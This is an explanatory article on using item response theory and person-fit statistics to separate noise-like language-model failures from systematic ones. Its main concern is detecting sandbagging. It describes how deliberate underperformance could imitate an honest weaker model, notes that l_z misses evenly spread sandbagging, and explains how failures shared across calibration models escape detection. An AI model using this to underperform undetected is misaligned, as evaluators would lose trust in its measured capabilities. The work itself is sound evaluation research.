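# Using question difficulty to tell noise-like from systematic failures in language models

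## The question and the item response model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analysing tests. It uses only a table of who answered which questions correctly to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is, and it places both on a single scale. Psychologists and educational testers developed it for human exams. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to AI systems, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers compare these models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (called items) with known answers.

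IRT can also help sort failures. Given estimates of a language model's ability and each item's difficulty, it predicts how likely the model is to fail each item. Failures on items the model was likely to get right may have another explanation, such as a gap in the training data, a faulty question or deliberate underperformance.

Suppose two language models take the same ten-question test, and Model A misses only the three hardest questions while Model B misses only the three easiest. Both score 70%, so a leaderboard would list them as equals. Model A's failures are what we would expect from a test-taker at the limit of its ability. Model B's are odd, because the skill that solved the hardest questions should have been enough for the easiest ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, call a system that does well on hard items and badly on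 easy ones "a strange specimen". Accuracy cannot show this oddity because it measures only how many answers were correct, not which ones.

### Pattern and motive

The pattern in Model B's failures is a reason for suspicion, but it does not by itself show that the model is failing deliberately.

A failure is noise-like if it is random given the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and systematic if it has some cause beyond difficulty and chance. Separately, a failure is strategic if the wrong answer serves a purpose, and benign otherwise. The main strategic case is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing differently on a test so that the result misstates what the model can or would do. The strategy need not be the model's own. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers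 induce in order to study it from sandbagging that emerges from a model's learned objectives or behaviour.

Many systematic failures are benign. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a calculator that can multiply only even numbers. Its failures follow a strict rule unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, but they are not a sign of scheming. When an ordinary pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, the failures are due to difficulty.

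Conversely, deliberate underperformance can look like ordinary weakness. A model aiming for a score of 50% could answer the easier half of a test correctly and deliberately miss the harder half, and its answers would look like those of an honest, weaker model. Cruder methods of lowering a score do seem to produce a different pattern. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a model they had deliberately weakened missed more easy questions and answered more hard ones correctly than a naturally weaker model with the same score.

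This bears on a dispute about whether to treat AI failures as accidents or as the work of an adversary. Accidents can be handled like faults in any unreliable equipment, with redundancy, more testing or a second attempt. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring if failures are accidents, but not if the model may be working against the tester. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which view fits better. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter from run to run. They argue that failures made mostly of variance will resemble industrial accidents, and that failures made mostly of bias will look like misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

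Consistent failure is evidence that the failure has a cause, but any motive needs separate evidence. A language model that has absorbed a false fact will give the same wrong answer thirty times out of thirty without having any goal. A model that answers correctly will also be marked wrong every time if the answer key is wrong. IRT helps with the earlier step of deciding whether difficulty alone explains the failures. It needs only the model's answers, which is useful because, as *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) points out, an evaluator may not have access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

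### From exams to benchmarks

The intuition that makes Model B look strange is older than IRT. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace it to Walker, who proposed in 1931 that a person who can answer a harder question should also be able to answer easier ones on the same topic. Walker also suggested an index of how far real answers depart from that rule. In the 1940s Guttman turned the rule into a strict model in which test-takers pass every item up to their level and fail every item above it. Real answers are less regular. Thurstone had already shown in the 1920s how to build random error into comparisons, and in 1952 Lord described the chance of a correct answer as a smooth curve that rises with ability. Rasch (1960) and Birnbaum (1968) gave IRT the logistic formulas used today. Large admissions tests such as the GRE came to rely on IRT.

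IRT came to machine learning much later. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, believed they were the first to use it in language processing. Their items were 180 pairs of sentences, and test-takers had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Roughly 980 crowd workers answered each pair, and their answers provided a human scale on which software could be placed. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo instead treated AI systems as the test-takers, fitting IRT models to the results of about 40 learning techniques on Atari video games. Most work on language models also uses AI systems as the test-takers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated item properties from the answers of 102 language models, and Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks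 with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114.

### The formula, one parameter at a time

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability P that a test-taker of ability θ (theta) answers an item of difficulty b correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P depends only on the gap between θ and b. An item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which P is one half. P is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and 0.95 when it is three units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

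This version treats every item as equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones, which few real tests are. The two-parameter model therefore adds discrimination, a, which multiplies the gap:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2 the curve is steeper. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty now succeeds 88% of the time, and one a unit below succeeds 12% of the time, where the one-parameter model gives 73% and 27%. (Some authors, among them Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, also multiply the gap by a constant, 1.702, so discrimination values from different papers are not always comparable.)

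On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless test-taker gets some answers right. The three-parameter model handles this with a guessing floor, c, typically 0.25 where there are four options:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Difficulty is now the ability at which the probability of success is halfway between the floor and 1, here 0.625. Land and Bikel note that the floor can be lower than the success rate of random guessing when one of the wrong options systematically attracts models.

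The last addition is a ceiling, d, for slips by test-takers who are easily good enough:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With d = 0.95, even the most able test-taker misses the item one time in twenty. The table shows how each step affects an item of difficulty 0.

| Formula | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| With discrimination a = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
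| With guessing floor c = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| With slip ceiling d = 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced the ceiling but found that it improved the fit on only two of their four data sets and generally left students' ability estimates unchanged. The ceiling may not be worth adding for measuring ability, but it matters for spotting suspicious failures, as the right-hand column shows. Without a ceiling, a test-taker at θ = 3 misses this item about once in 540 attempts, so a miss looks worth investigating. With a ceiling of 0.95, the same miss happens about once in 19 attempts. The choice of formula therefore largely determines how surprising it is when a strong model gets an easy question wrong.

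### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The analyst has to estimate the abilities and item properties using only a table with a row for each language model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. For any proposed values, the formula gives the probability of each cell's entry, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole table. The estimates are the values that make the observed table most probable.

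Birnbaum's procedure, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe it, alternates between the two sides:

1. Start with a rough ability for each model, such as its number of correct answers.
2. Treat those abilities as true and find the item properties that best fit the table.
3. Treat those item properties as true and find the abilities that best fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

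Takayama and Shimizu use the same kind of alternation and warn that it can miss the best solution, because ability and discrimination are multiplied together in the formula. Rerunning the fit from different starting values is a sensible precaution.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the gaps between them, and so none of the predictions. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the calibration set, the group of models whose answers were used to make the estimates. A different calibration set would give different numbers.

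Estimating all the abilities and item properties jointly can also cause a statistical problem. Sijtsma and Junker explain that because every new test-taker adds an unknown ability, the item estimates may fail to converge on the true values however much data is collected. The usual solution is to assume a distribution of abilities and average over it while estimating the items. Land and Bikel instead estimate abilities first, using about 16,300 items on which stronger models generally did better, with the floor set at chance and the ceiling at 1. They then hold those abilities fixed and fit each item separately, with a free floor and ceiling.

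The trap is worse with language models, because the table has few test-takers and many questions, the reverse of a human exam. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models and 41,871 items. Running the same model again may reduce the noise in its answers, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it does not add another independent test-taker. Deciding where to get difficulty estimates and how far to trust them is therefore a separate problem.

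Once the item properties have been estimated, we can score a new model by holding them fixed and finding the θ that makes its answers most probable. Estimating the items first, without the new model, is also the right order when that model is under suspicion, because its odd answers then don't affect the difficulty estimates. Hofmann and colleagues kept their six test models, and relatives of those models, out of the calibration set.

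One might expect the ability estimate to expose Model B. It does not. In the two-parameter model the best estimate of θ is the value that satisfies

Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where xⱼ is 1 if the answer to item j was correct and 0 if it was wrong. When all items discriminate equally, the left side is just the number of correct answers, so Models A and B receive exactly the same ability. When discrimination varies, two models with equal accuracy can get different abilities, and Lalor and colleagues stress that a high accuracy does not guarantee a high IRT score. But difficulty earns no extra credit here. If both models answer the same items, a correct answer to a hard question counts for no more than a correct answer to an easy one of equal discrimination.

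The difference appears only in the item-by-item predictions. If the ten questions have difficulties evenly spaced from −2.25 to 2.25, seven correct answers give θ ≈ 1.22 under the one-parameter model. A test-taker at that level should get the easiest question right 97% of the time and the hardest 26% of the time, and should miss all three of the easiest questions about once in 8,700 tests. Model A's set of answers is about 36,000 times as probable as Model B's, though the two models have the same score and estimated ability. Person-fit statistics turn such comparisons into formal tests.

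### What counts as noise

Those probabilities hold only if three assumptions do. Sijtsma and Junker state them formally, and in plainer terms they are as follows.

The item response model assumes that a single number, the ability θ, captures everything about the test-taker that affects how it answers the items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect this of language models, which is that they all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, and that shared objective may dominate their performance on very different benchmarks. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, cite an analysis of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation across benchmarks, leaving about a third to other factors. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each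 benchmark after a single scale across all of them worked less well. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each model a separate ability for each prompt language.

**Independence given ability.** Once θ is known, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. The probability of a whole answer sheet is then the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(x₁, …, x_J | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(x_J | θ)

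Ten questions about the same short story would break this, since one misreading could sink them all.

**Success rises with ability.** The item response model assumes that on every item, a more able test-taker is at least as likely to succeed as a less able one. In four of the 41 Atari games that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo could analyse, success instead fell as ability rose. One was *Tennis*, possibly because a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

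Faulty or mixed benchmarks can violate any of the three assumptions, and the result may look like a fault in the language model under test. The assumptions are still worth making because, as Sijtsma and Junker note, an item response model that drops any of them completely merely re-expresses the data. A baseline that flexible would fit Model B as easily as Model A, so no pattern of failures could count as evidence against it.

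Under these assumptions, a model's failures are noise-like when its answers behave as independent flips of weighted coins, one per item, where the coin for item j lands on "correct" with probability Pⱼ(θ). The model itself need not answer at random. A model that always gives its most likely answer may repeat the same mistake on every run, which Hägele and colleagues would count as pure bias. Its failures can still be noise-like in the IRT sense, as long as nothing except ability and the properties of the items helps predict which questions it misses.

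Noise-like failures can also fall on easy questions. The test-taker at θ = 1.22 has a 3% chance of missing the easiest of the ten items, so on a benchmark with 1,000 items that easy, it should miss about 30. Those misses need no special explanation if they are scattered across topics. But if 28 of them concern organic chemistry, which makes up only a small part of the benchmark, the failures are systematic. The cause might be too little training data on chemistry, a batch of wrong answer keys, or a model that deliberately underperforms on the subject.

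## How departures from the expected pattern are measured

Once the item response model has given a probability of success for every item, an analyst can compare those probabilities with the language model's answers. The measures differ mainly in whether they cover a single answer, all of a language model's answers, its answers to a chosen group of items, or many language models' answers to one item.

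As an example, two language models take a five-item test with item difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Both have an estimated ability of 0 from earlier tests. Under the one-parameter formula, each model's chances of passing the items, from easiest to hardest, are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12. Model E passes only the three easiest items and Model H only the three hardest, so both score 3 out of 5.

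### A single answer

The residual on an item is the observed result x (1 or 0) minus the expected result P. Model H misses the easiest item, so its residual is 0 − 0.88 = −0.88. Model E passes the same item, and its residual is +0.12. A large negative residual marks a failure on an item that the model was expected to pass, given its ability, while a large positive one marks an unexpected success, for instance on a hard question whose answer the model had memorised.

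Dividing by the standard deviation of the answer puts residuals from different items on a common footing:

z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P))

Model H's miss has a standardized residual of −2.72. A value that low would occur about once in 300 draws from a normal distribution, but a model at ability 0 misses this item 12% of the time. The normal curve fits poorly because an item has only two outcomes, and the fit gets worse as items get easier. When P is 0.99, a pass gives z = +0.10 and a miss gives z = −9.95, yet a miss still happens once in 100 attempts. A single residual is therefore weak evidence of anything.

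### Infit and outfit

The oldest way to pool residuals in Rasch modelling is to square them and take an average. He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016), in *TopicResponse*, give the two standard versions. Applied to one test-taker and n items, they are:

Outfit = (1/n) Σ z²

Infit = Σ (x − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Outfit and infit both have an expected value of 1. Values above 1 mean that the answers are less predictable than the item response model implies, and values below 1 mean that they are more predictable. Model H has an outfit of 4.24 and an infit of 3.36, while Model E has an outfit of 0.40 and an infit of 0.50.

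Outfit is highly sensitive to isolated surprises, such as a careless slip on an easy item or a lucky guess on a hard one. A miss on an item with a predicted probability of success of P = 0.99 adds 99 to the sum of squares, while any answer to an item with P = 0.5 adds 1. Infit reduces this sensitivity by giving more weight to items near the test-taker's level, where answers are most informative. The same miss adds 0.98 to infit's numerator, and an answer at P = 0.5 adds 0.25. A model with a high outfit and an ordinary infit has probably made a few very surprising errors, which are worth reading one by one.

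He and colleagues report that analysts usually accept values from 0.7 to 1.3, or from 0.8 to 1.2. These rules of thumb work badly on short tests. Model E falls outside both ranges even though its answers are perfectly regular. A model at ability 0 will pass the two easiest items and fail the two hardest 41% of the time, and every such set of answers has an outfit of 0.40. The same problem occurs in real data. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and language-model answers on seven-item scales of computer and mobile-device skills. Infit fell below 0.70 in 37% to 38% of human records and 43% to 53% of language-model records. For finding odd failures, high values are the ones that matter, and the cutoff is better set from simulated or real answers at the same test length.

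### Guttman errors

A cruder measure, the number of Guttman errors, uses only the order of the difficulties. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Model H failed the two easiest items and passed the three harder ones, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 errors, the most possible with a score of 3 out of 5. Model E has none. The maximum is the number of passes times the number of failures, so it depends on the score. Analysts therefore usually divide the error count by the maximum when they compare models with different scores.

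The count is easy to explain, and errors in the difficulty estimates don't affect it as long as the order is right. But it gives every pair the same weight, however far apart the two difficulties are. Model H has six Guttman errors whether the five difficulties are spaced 1 apart or 0.1 apart, but Model E's answers are about 400 times as probable as Model H's in the first case and only 1.8 times as probable in the second. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* warns that Guttman errors can miss subtler misfit. It describes a related statistic, U3, as more sensitive to small departures from the difficulty order but unreliable on short tests.

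### The probability of the whole answer sheet

The psychometricians Meijer and Sijtsma criticised infit and outfit for adding up how surprising each answer is without calculating how probable the whole set of answers is. *Person Fit Statistics*, a note for users of Rasch models, replies that this is true but beside the point, because a tester needs to know how far misfit distorts the ability estimate, and an improbable set of answers may distort it very little. That reply is fair when the aim is to measure ability, but deciding whether a model's failures look like noise depends on the probability of the whole pattern.

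The most widely used statistic of this kind is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It takes four steps.

First, compute the log-likelihood of the answer sheet, which is the logarithm of its probability. Since answers are independent once ability is known, this is a sum over items:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

The log-likelihood of Model E's results is ln 0.88 + ln 0.73 + ln 0.50 + ln 0.73 + ln 0.88 = −1.57, where the last two terms are the logs of its chances of failing the two hardest items. For Model H, the log-likelihood is −7.57.

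These numbers mean little alone, because longer tests always have lower log-likelihoods. The second step is therefore to find the value that a test-taker of this ability would get on average. Replacing each x by its expected value P gives

expected l = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

which is −2.59 here.

Third, subtract. Most terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of residuals:

l − expected l = Σ (x − P) w, where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

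The weight w is the log-odds of success. In the one-parameter model, it equals θ − b, or ability minus difficulty. The table shows what each item contributes.

| Difficulty | P | Weight w | Model E's contribution | Model H's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.238 | −1.762 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.269 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.269 | −0.731 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.238 | −1.762 |
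| Total | | | 1.01 | −4.99 |

Fourth, divide by the standard deviation of that sum. Each answer has variance P(1 − P), so the variance of the sum is Σ P(1 − P)w², which is 1.23 here, and its square root is 1.11. The results are

Model E: l_z = 1.01 / 1.11 = +0.9

Model H: l_z = −4.99 / 1.11 = −4.5

Large negative values of l_z indicate misfit. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z, and the effect grows with the distance between the item's difficulty and the model's ability. The item at difficulty 0 does not affect l_z, whether the model passes or fails it.

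Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, points out that infit and outfit are also weighted sums of residuals, so the measures differ only in their weights. A failure on an item four units below the model's ability counts about 7.5 times as much in outfit as a failure on an item two units below, twice as much in l_z and 1.3 times as much in infit. A few wrong answer keys on very easy questions can therefore dominate a strong model's outfit while changing its l_z much less.

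### Why l_z needs correcting

Analysts long compared l_z with the standard normal distribution, in which a value below −1.645 should occur 5% of the time. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, explain that this comparison is correct only if the true ability is known and the test is infinitely long. Neither condition holds in practice, and the resulting errors go in different directions.

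Analysts usually estimate a language model's ability from the same answers whose fit they are testing, so the estimate absorbs some of the departure from the expected pattern. In the one-parameter item response model, the maximum-likelihood estimate forces the residuals to sum to zero. A language model that happens to do better than its ability predicts on every kind of item therefore receives a higher ability estimate. This constraint makes the variance of the weighted sum of residuals in l_z smaller than the formula assumes, so l_z stays too close to zero and analysts miss cases of real misfit.

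Snijders worked out the correct variance in 2001 by adjusting the weight on each item. Sinharay reaches the same result more simply, by subtracting a single term:

corrected variance = Σ P(1 − P)w² − (Σ P′w)² / I

Here P′ is the slope of an item's curve at the estimated ability, and I is the test information, Σ (P′)² / (P(1 − P)). The inverse of I approximates the variance of the ability estimate. The subtracted term can't be negative, which explains why simulations repeatedly found that using estimated ability shrinks the spread. Dividing by the square root of the corrected variance gives the statistic l_z*.

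In the five-item example the correction hardly matters. Estimating ability from the five answers gives 0.59 for both models, and the correction changes their l_z values from +0.99 and −4.43 to +1.02 and −4.52. The change is small because the item difficulties lie almost evenly around 0.59, so the positive and negative weights in the subtracted term nearly cancel. They no longer cancel when a model's ability is far above the difficulty of the items. On a long test made of many copies of these five items, estimating ability from the answers would cut the variance of l_z by 47% for a model at ability 2. An analyst using the uncorrected l_z with a nominal 5% cutoff would then flag only about 1.2% of ordinary models. Strong models are often tested on easy benchmarks in AI evaluation, so the correction is worth making.

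A short test causes the opposite problem because it gives l_z a long negative tail. In the example, l_z can't rise above +0.9 but can fall to −4.5. Under the normal curve, the chance of a value of −4.5 or lower is about one in 280,000. The true chance, found by multiplying the item probabilities, is about one in 970. Model H is still unusual, but much less so than the normal curve implies. Gorney and colleagues found that with both problems present, strict cutoffs such as 1% produce too many false alarms and loose ones produce too few. They combined Snijders's correction with three existing adjustments for skewness, and in their simulations the combined versions kept false alarms under control while retaining reasonable power.

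Textbooks and software based on Snijders's work also subtract an estimated mean from the statistic. Sinharay shows that the true mean is zero on long tests and that the subtraction is unnecessary. The subtraction has no effect with maximum-likelihood ability estimates, because the estimated mean is then zero, but it does with some other estimates. Sinharay simulated 12-item tests whose takers all followed the item response model. At a nominal rate of 1%, the R package *PerFit* (Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen, 2016) flagged 1.6% of them when it used a weighted-likelihood estimate, and the version without the subtraction flagged 1.2%. With 72 items, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%. Benchmarks for language models often have hundreds of items, so the subtraction matters mainly for short tests and small subsets of a benchmark.

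Evaluators can also set the cutoff from observed scores instead of a normal curve. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, computed l_z for 171 language models on a set of harmful requests and put the cutoff at the tenth percentile of the results. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 10% among models like those in the group, whatever the shape of the distribution. A flag then means that a model departs from the difficulty order more than its peers do, whereas a normal cutoff would flag most ordinary language models if they all departed from that order in similar ways. The method assumes that few models in the comparison group have the fault under investigation.

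### What a whole-pattern test misses

The main attraction of l_z is that an analyst can compute it without any theory of how a model might be failing, but it detects some kinds of misfit better than others. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that l_z is by construction most sensitive to random answering. Random guessing makes every answer sheet equally probable, so whether guessing explains a given sheet better than the fitted model does depends only on the sheet's probability under the fitted model, which l_z measures. It is worse at detecting patterns such as choosing the same option for every question, or underperformance that imitates a weaker model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that l_z caught most selective sandbagging but missed most sandbagging applied evenly to all items.

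l_z also can't detect patterns unrelated to difficulty, because its calculation doesn't use an item's topic, length or format. In the earlier example, a model missed 30 of 1,000 very easy questions, and 28 of those misses were in organic chemistry. All 1,000 items have the same P and therefore the same weight, and the number of misses is exactly what the model's ability predicts, so its l_z is 0, which is an ordinary result.

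### Excess failures in a slice

To find the chemistry problem, the analyst has to add up residuals within chemistry. For any slice, meaning a group of items that share a stated property, the excess is

excess failures = observed failures − Σ (1 − P)

where the sum runs over the items in the slice. If ability is known, the excess has variance Σ P(1 − P), and dividing by the square root of that gives a standard score. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions are on organic chemistry. The expected number of misses there is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The model missed 28, which is 22 standard deviations too many. On the other 950 questions it missed 2 where about 28 were expected.

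Unlike an ordinary breakdown of accuracy by topic, this measure subtracts the failures expected from the questions' difficulty. If a model scores 40% on one topic and 80% on another only because the first topic's questions are harder, the excess of failures over the expected number will be near zero in both.

In *Asymptotic distribution of an IRT person fit index*, Kogut (1988) gave such tests a formal basis in the Rasch model. Kogut proved that on long tests the residual totals of several subtests jointly follow a normal distribution, and that an index built from them follows a chi-square distribution. The details depend on whether ability is known or estimated, and the difference can be large with slices.

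Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult items, and a model passes 40 of the 50 items outside a slice but only 20 of the 50 inside it. An ability estimate based on the whole test predicts 60% success everywhere, so the slice shows 10 excess failures and the rest shows 10 excess successes. The failures in the slice have lowered the ability estimate, which halves the measured deficit and makes the model appear unusually good at everything else. Estimating ability only from the items outside the slice restores the full excess of 20 failures, but adds some uncertainty because the estimate uses fewer items. The standard deviation of the excess is 4, compared with 2.8 if ability were known, so the excess is five standard deviations and still very hard to attribute to chance.

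The analyst also has to name the slice before looking at the failures. Any set of random failures will contain some cluster that looks meaningful, such as questions that mention rivers or have long third options. A significance test on such a cluster is worthless unless it allows for all the other clusters the analyst could have noticed. The choice between a whole-pattern test and a slice test therefore depends on what the analyst already suspects. Sinharay notes that a specific statistic may have more power when the expected departure is specific. One example is a test of whether a person shows the same ability on two sets of items, which is close to a slice test.

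### Differential item functioning

The measures so far take one model and look across items. Differential item functioning (DIF) takes one item and looks across groups of models. An item shows DIF if models of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing it:

P(x = 1 | θ, group 1) ≠ P(x = 1 | θ, group 2)

A gap in average scores between groups of models is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 20% of weak models and 80% of strong models pass an item, regardless of who built them. If one developer has 5 weak and 15 strong models and another has 15 weak and 5 strong, the first developer's models pass the item 65% of the time and the second's 35% of the time. There is still no DIF, because models of the same strength pass at the same rate whichever developer built them.

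The Mantel–Haenszel method tests an item for differential item functioning (DIF) by sorting models into bands of similar ability, comparing two groups' odds of passing the item within each band, and combining the results. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used it with three bands on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a model passes by refusing, so "ability" here means a general tendency to refuse. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and found a handful of items on which equally refusal-prone models behaved differently depending on the developer. They set the cutoff using the largest statistic from each of 5,000 simulated sets of answers with no DIF, which accounts for the number of items tested.

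Most of those flags disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on refusal of the same kind of request instead of overall refusal. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. If models are matched on one overall score, a developer whose models are stricter about copyright than about other requests will show DIF on copyright items. The flags may come from averaging over different behaviours, though Stewart and colleagues do not rule out real differences between developers in particular domains.

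Groups can also be versions of a test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models the same questions translated into several languages and estimated item difficulties separately in each. The raw difficulties can't be compared, because the models may be less able in Swahili than in English and each language's scale has its own arbitrary zero. Dhar and colleagues therefore aligned each language's scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested how far every other item had moved. On a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, some items kept almost the same rank everywhere, while others shifted across much of the range. Dhar and colleagues concluded that the instability came from particular items, not from a general effect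 of language.

The result depends on the anchors. If translation into Swahili made all the anchor items harder by the same amount, the alignment would cancel out the change and the remaining items would seem to have become easier.

Differential item functioning (DIF) can help to interpret an odd failure by a single model. If a model misses an easy item in French and equally able models also miss it in French, it makes sense to check the translation before examining the model.

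### Why misfit names no cause

Suppose three models are each marked wrong on the two easiest of the five items and right on the rest. One failed the two items deliberately, one was marked against a faulty answer key, and one gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Their marks are identical, so each has an l_z of −4.5, and no refinement of the formula could distinguish them. The statistic can't identify the cause of misfit in people either. On a mathematics test, misfit can come from guessing, cheating or taking a different approach to the questions, according to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*. Itaya and Hayashi (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory*, add inattention, low motivation and differential item functioning (DIF).

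Sinharay advises exam authorities never to treat a person-fit statistic alone as proof of fraud, and to combine it with evidence such as seating charts, video and interviews. For language models, an evaluator can check the wording of the missed questions, the answer key, the model's written reasoning, and its answers to the same questions under a different prompt.

The predictions may also be wrong. Odd answers in the calibration set can distort P, and any error in P carries over into the residual. Itaya and Hayashi describe the standard way of estimating item properties as highly sensitive to careless answers and random guessing, and propose a method that gives improbable answer sheets less weight. If many calibration models share a fault on some group of items, those items will be estimated as hard, and another model with the same fault will show no excess failures on them.

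## Where difficulty estimates come from and what each one hides

Overestimating a question's difficulty makes a strange failure look ordinary, and underestimating it does the reverse. Analysts can estimate difficulty from other language models' answers, people's performance, or the content of the question. These sources often disagree, sometimes so much that a failure that looks ordinary by one estimate looks very strange by another.

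### Other models' answers

Difficulty estimates usually come from fitting a calibration set's table of results, as described earlier. The analyst's main decision is which models to include. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) included as many as they could. They downloaded results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran many models on the same tests, which gave them between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six benchmarks.

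By contrast, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used 12 models for most of their 25 benchmarks. They ranked models by overall capability, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals, took one model from each, and added a few from the very top and bottom. The spread matters because equally strong models would all pass the easier items, so those items could not be ranked by difficulty. Each model attempted each item up to 32 times, so the table held success rates instead of single passes and failures. For agentic benchmarks, where a model works through a task in many steps, they used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models.

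Difficulty estimated this way predicts failures fairly well. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets, hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the one-parameter model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. Given a random pair of hidden answers, one correct and one incorrect, the fitted model assigns the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised this to 87%. Kordi and colleagues checked their estimates on the Qwen3 models, which were not in their calibration set, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

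But good prediction is compatible with the main weakness of the method. A failure that every model shares is the easiest kind to predict.

### How a shared failure disappears

In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten calibration models and a hundred people answer five questions, and then a new model answers the same questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the members of each group are equally able and that the new model matched both groups on earlier tests. The share of a group that answered a question correctly is then the new model's expected chance of doing so.

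| Item | Calibration models passing | People passing | New model | Residual, model-based difficulty | Residual, human-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two long numbers | 9 of 10 | 90% | Pass | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Count the vowels in a sentence | 0 of 10 | 95% | Fail | 0.00 | −0.95 |
| Give the date of an obscure treaty | 9 of 10 | 10% | Pass | +0.10 | +0.90 |
| Prove a hard theorem | 2 of 10 | 20% | Fail | −0.20 | −0.20 |
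| Answer a question about a short story | 9 of 10 | 90% | Fail | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The new model's failure on the short story stands out whether people or the calibration models are used to estimate difficulty, but its failure to count vowels stands out only when people are used. No calibration model can count vowels either, so the fitted item response model rates the question as extremely hard and predicts that the new model will fail it, leaving a residual of zero. The failure may still have a systematic cause, such as the way language models break text into chunks, but the residuals can't reveal it.

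The sharing doesn't have to be total. Let P be the chance that a model without the fault passes an item, and let q be the fraction of calibration models with a fault that makes them always fail it. Then the estimated chance of success is (1 − q)P, and a new model with the same fault gets a residual of

−(1 − q)P

With P = 0.9, a new model that fails because of the fault has a residual of −0.90 if no calibration model has the fault, −0.45 if half of them do, and −0.09 if nine in ten do. In the last case, a new model without the fault has a residual of +0.91 when it passes, so the sound model looks odd instead. This is a problem when looking for sandbagging. If most current models deliberately underperformed on questions about dangerous chemistry, IRT would rate those questions as very hard, and a model that answered them honestly might look as if it had memorised the answers.

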